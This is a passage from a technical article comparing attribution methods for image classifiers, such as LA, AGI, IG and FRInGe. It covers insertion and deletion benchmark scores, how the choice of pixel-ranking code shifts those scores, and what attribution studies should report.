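The difference between insertion and deletion matters most for the adversarial methods. *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration*, the 2024 paper that introduced LA, compares twelve methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. The table gives its results for Inception-v3. The last two columns show results from the same experiment run with the pixel-ranking code from earlier papers.

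| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion, earlier code | Deletion, earlier code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LA | 0.544 | 0.074 | 0.646 | 0.067 |
| AttEXplore | 0.443 | 0.081 | 0.619 | 0.044 |
| AGI | 0.404 | 0.087 | 0.572 | 0.058 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.343 | 0.288 | 0.375 | 0.265 |
| MFABA | 0.323 | 0.099 | 0.538 | 0.064 |
| Plain gradient | 0.312 | 0.102 | 0.533 | 0.063 |
| BIG | 0.205 | 0.094 | 0.484 | 0.054 |
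| SmoothGrad | 0.187 | 0.037 | 0.389 | 0.033 |
| IG | 0.109 | 0.045 | 0.321 | 0.043 |
| Guided IG | 0.106 | 0.039 | 0.319 | 0.034 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.093 | 0.070 | 0.295 | 0.042 |
| Fast IG, a quick approximation of IG | 0.056 | 0.085 | 0.202 | 0.046 |

LA has the best insertion score by a wide margin but comes fifth on deletion. Guided IG is tenth on insertion and second on deletion. Across all twelve methods, the rank correlation between the first two columns is about −0.4, so a method that does well on one test tends to do badly on the other.

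The paper handles this by giving insertion more weight. It argues, with reasoning that also motivates LA, that once the important features are gone, the importance of the remaining ones means little, so only the first few steps of a deletion test are informative. But an insertion test begins with the important features gone. LA defines an image as out-of-distribution if it can't sustain the original decision, so every step of an insertion test is out-of-distribution until the model predicts the original class again. The argument therefore counts against insertion at least as much as against deletion, and the measurements in *Back to the Baseline* point to the same conclusion.

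It is useful to look at both scores because insertion measures how quickly a map identifies enough evidence for the class, while deletion measures how quickly it identifies all of it. Suppose either of two visible wheels is enough for the model to output "car". A map that ranks one wheel first restores the prediction quickly in an insertion test, but in a deletion test the prediction holds until both wheels are gone. A method can therefore do well on one test and poorly on the other even when both tests work correctly.

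### How the order of the pixels is computed

The last two columns of the table differ from the first two because the LA paper changed how the test ranks pixels. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, and these methods give each value its own attribution. The LA paper found that the published code for RISE, BIG, AGI and MFABA ranked each colour channel separately, and replaced this with one ranking of all the values together.

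Suppose a picture has two pixels with these attributions:

| Pixel | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

If the first step replaces three values, the earlier code takes the highest value in each channel, namely A's red and B's green and blue. The new code takes both reds and B's blue. Ranking whole pixels by their largest absolute attribution would instead take all three of A's values. The network would therefore receive a different image in each case, although the attributions are the same.

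The paper calls the earlier ranking a bias and the new one a correction. The new ranking is a correction if a feature means a single colour value, which matches how the methods compute attributions. But people usually read heatmaps pixel by pixel, and replacing only a pixel's red value changes its colour without removing the pixel. This issue doesn't affect RISE's own maps, because RISE gives each pixel a single score.

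The change lowers IG's insertion score from 0.321 to 0.109 but LA's only from 0.646 to 0.544, so LA's score goes from about twice IG's to about five times IG's. On deletion, LA loses to AttEXplore on all four networks with the old ranking and beats it on all four with the new one. The same reversal appears on Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG16 in the paper's second set of 1,000 photographs. (The new-ranking figures for the fourth network, MaxViT-T, are identical to those for VGG16 for every method, which must be a copying error.) On VGG16, AttEXplore also leads LA on insertion with the old ranking, by 0.443 to 0.437, but LA leads on the second set, so that difference is probably noise.

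### Where the 38.21% comes from

The LA paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 38.21% over state-of-the-art methods, and the introduction adds an 11.52% reduction in deletion scores. The paper doesn't specify which methods these averages include. They can't include all eleven methods LA was compared with, because LA's average relative gain in insertion over all of them is about 350%, which is so high because methods such as Fast IG have very low scores. Both published figures match LA's average gain over only AGI and AttEXplore across the four networks.

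The headline improvement follows from the table if LA is compared only with AGI and AttEXplore, a restriction that is not stated. The restriction is reasonable, since these are the strongest adversarial methods in the table, and it makes the claim more modest. The choice of ranking code matters far more. With the earlier code, the same calculation gives an insertion gain of about 8.6%, and LA's deletion scores become about 17% worse on average than those of AGI and AttEXplore. More than three quarters of the headline improvement therefore depends on how the test orders colour values.

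### The same methods in another comparison

*FRInGe* offers a check from a group that developed none of these adversarial methods. Two researchers at the University of Vienna ran AGI and nine other published methods on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs and six networks in 2026, alongside their own method, which searches for an input with an undecided prediction. Five of the methods on Inception-v3 also appear in the LA table:

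| Method | Insertion, LA paper | Insertion, *FRInGe* | Deletion, LA paper | Deletion, *FRInGe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 0.404 | 0.573 | 0.087 | 0.321 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.343 | 0.634 | 0.288 | 0.267 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.187 | 0.690 | 0.037 | 0.206 |
| IG | 0.109 | 0.647 | 0.045 | 0.271 |
| Guided IG | 0.106 | 0.675 | 0.039 | 0.242 |

The two papers rank the methods by insertion in nearly reverse order, with AGI going from first to last and Guided IG from last to second. Their deletion rankings agree better, and SmoothGrad and Guided IG take the first two places in both. The steadiness of insertion in *Back to the Baseline* would suggest the opposite, but five methods on one network are too few to overturn its result.

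Several differences between the tests could explain the reversal. *FRInGe* replaces pixels with those from a blurred copy of the photograph. For a typical 224-pixel photograph, each pixel in the copy is the average of a 23 × 23 square. The LA paper describes its starting image only as typically all black or all white. *FRInGe* also ranks whole pixels by their largest absolute attribution, and rescales the network's confidence so that the blurred copy counts as 0 and the original as 1. The two groups may also have run AGI with different settings. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

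The next table gives insertion and deletion scores, in that order, for all six networks in *FRInGe*.

| Network | IG | AGI | SmoothGrad | FRInGe | Blur IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.647 / 0.271 | 0.573 / 0.321 | 0.690 / 0.206 | 0.709 / 0.240 | 0.758 / 0.174 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.415 / 0.178 | 0.347 / 0.212 | 0.477 / 0.122 | 0.492 / 0.130 | 0.563 / 0.096 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.481 / 0.226 | 0.423 / 0.257 | 0.582 / 0.144 | 0.581 / 0.161 | 0.621 / 0.128 |
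| ResNet-101 | 0.570 / 0.278 | 0.511 / 0.315 | 0.646 / 0.187 | 0.641 / 0.228 | 0.694 / 0.166 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.587 / 0.324 | 0.538 / 0.358 | 0.682 / 0.215 | 0.681 / 0.265 | 0.704 / 0.206 |
| VGG-19 | 0.450 / 0.170 | 0.448 / 0.192 | 0.522 / 0.113 | 0.503 / 0.119 | 0.567 / 0.098 |

AGI does worse than IG on both scores on every network, though the two nearly tie on insertion for VGG-19. In every earlier comparison by the developers of adversarial methods, AGI was well ahead of IG on insertion. AGI's advantage therefore depends on the test, though this doesn't prove that AGI is worse than IG.

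Blur Integrated Gradients, whose path gradually sharpens a blurred image, has the best scores in every row. The test also uses a blurred image as its replacement, so this result is expected if a method does well when its reference resembles the replacement. *FRInGe* mentions this explanation and says that testing it would require other replacements. SmoothGrad has no reference point, yet it beats FRInGe on deletion on all six networks and roughly matches it on insertion.

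FRInGe's best results come from a third score, Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which also measures how well the sizes of the attributions match the confidence recovered. Suppose the pixels restored so far hold 40% of the total attribution and bring back 70% of the confidence. The mismatch is 0.3, and subtracting it from 0.7 gives 0.4 for that step. On the insertion version of this score, FRInGe has a higher average than all ten outside methods on five of the six networks. But this test also restores pixels to a blurred image, so it depends on a replacement in the same way.

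### Can a test avoid the replacement value?

The infidelity score, which *FRInGe* also reports, uses faint noise across the whole image instead of removing pixels. It multiplies each feature's attribution by the noise added to that feature, sums the products, and compares the sum with the actual change in the class score. The difference is squared and averaged over 50 random noise patterns with a standard deviation of 0.02, and lower scores are better.

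This test doesn't use a colour to represent absence, but it shares a fault with the plain gradient. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, faint noise never changes the output, so an attribution of 0 gets the best infidelity score. IG was designed to avoid that answer, and its attribution of 1 scores worse. In the linear example, the gradient (3, 4) gets a perfect score of 0, while IG's attributions of 6 and 2 don't, even though they correctly divide up the difference between the model's output for the input and its output at (0, 0).

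The published infidelity scores also separate only some of the methods. On ResNet-18, IG is worse than most at 0.104, and Geodesic Integrated Gradients is far worse at 3,810. But seven of the eleven methods, including FRInGe, AGI and SmoothGrad, score between 0.057 and 0.063. A map of zeros would predict no change, so its score would be the average squared change in the output. Methods with very small attributions would score close to that value, which may be why these seven scores are so similar.

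### Measuring dependence directly

A better score, even on a perfect test, wouldn't mean that a method depends less on its reference point, because attributions can change completely while the score stays the same. For x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 2), IG attributes 0 and 2 to the two features with the reference (1, 0), and 2 and 0 with the reference (0, 2). With 0 as the replacement, the output drops to 0 whichever feature a deletion test removes first, and stays at 0 whichever feature an insertion test restores first. Both explanations therefore get identical scores on both tests, although each attributes the whole output to a different feature.

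Testing whether attributions depend on the reference point requires changing it while holding the network, image and explained class fixed, then comparing the attributions themselves. The worked example for the variant of IG by Myana and colleagues made this comparison for a toy function, x₁·x₂. For photographs, one could compute the rank correlation between the attribution maps for each pair of references, or the overlap between their top 10% of pixels.

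For a method that finds its own reference, the test has to vary whatever determines where the search ends. For AGI, this means the attack, its step size and the random choice of false classes. For FRInGe, it means the smoothing strength and the step limits. *FRInGe* varied these settings one at a time, but it recorded a combined quality score rather than the change in the maps. The LA paper's experiments with neighbourhood size and the experiments with Spectral Integrated Gradients have the same limitation.

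*FRInGe* compares maps directly in one test, Max Sensitivity, which varies the input rather than the reference point. The test adds faint noise to a photograph ten times and records the largest relative change in the attributions. On 64 photographs per network, FRInGe was slightly steadier than IG on ResNet-18 and VGG-19 and less steady on the other four networks. On Inception-v3, its median was 0.108, compared with 0.038 for IG. A method could pass this test with any reference point and still give a different map when the reference point changes.

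A correlation between two maps is hard to interpret without another correlation to compare it with. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. If changing the reference within one method also lowered the correlation to 0.5, the choice of reference would matter about as much as the choice of method. Methods that draw random samples also need a repeat run with the same reference, because some of the difference between two maps is sampling error.

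Low dependence on the reference isn't enough either. A method that gave every pixel the same score would be useless, even though its scores would never change with the reference. The plain gradient doesn't depend on a reference, but it fails under saturation. A convincing experiment would show both that the maps change less when the reference changes and that they still respond to the network. One way to test the second is to check whether the maps mark a corner patch that the network is known to rely on, as in the altered digits of Sturmfels and colleagues.

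### What a study should report

Until such tests are common, readers can at least ask which choices lie behind a score. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for stating these assumptions and organise them into five choices. The last column of the table below applies each choice to a method or test discussed above.

| Choice | What a study should state | Example |
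|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | The replacement value in a deletion test |
| Reference | What the method compares the input with | A black image for IG, the end of the attack for AGI |
| Path | Where the method collects gradients | A straight line for BIG, the attack's route for MFABA |
| Perturbation distribution | Which inputs count as nearby | LA's limit of 5% of each colour value |
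| Conservation rule | What the method passes back through the network | The change in output for DeepLIFT |

The reference can be a single input, such as all zeros, the average of the data or a blurred copy, or it can be a distribution of inputs. A study that reports "all zeros" also needs to state how the developer encoded the pixels. To reproduce an adversarial reference, another researcher would need the attack, its step size and limits, the false classes, the random seed and the share of photographs on which the attack succeeded.

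Tests, like methods, need to state the choices they make. *FRInGe* states its replacement image, ranking rule and rescaling, so a reader can see why Blur Integrated Gradients might have an advantage. The LA paper states its ranking rule and also reports the results under the old one. Without those results, no one could tell how much of the 38.21% depends on the rule.
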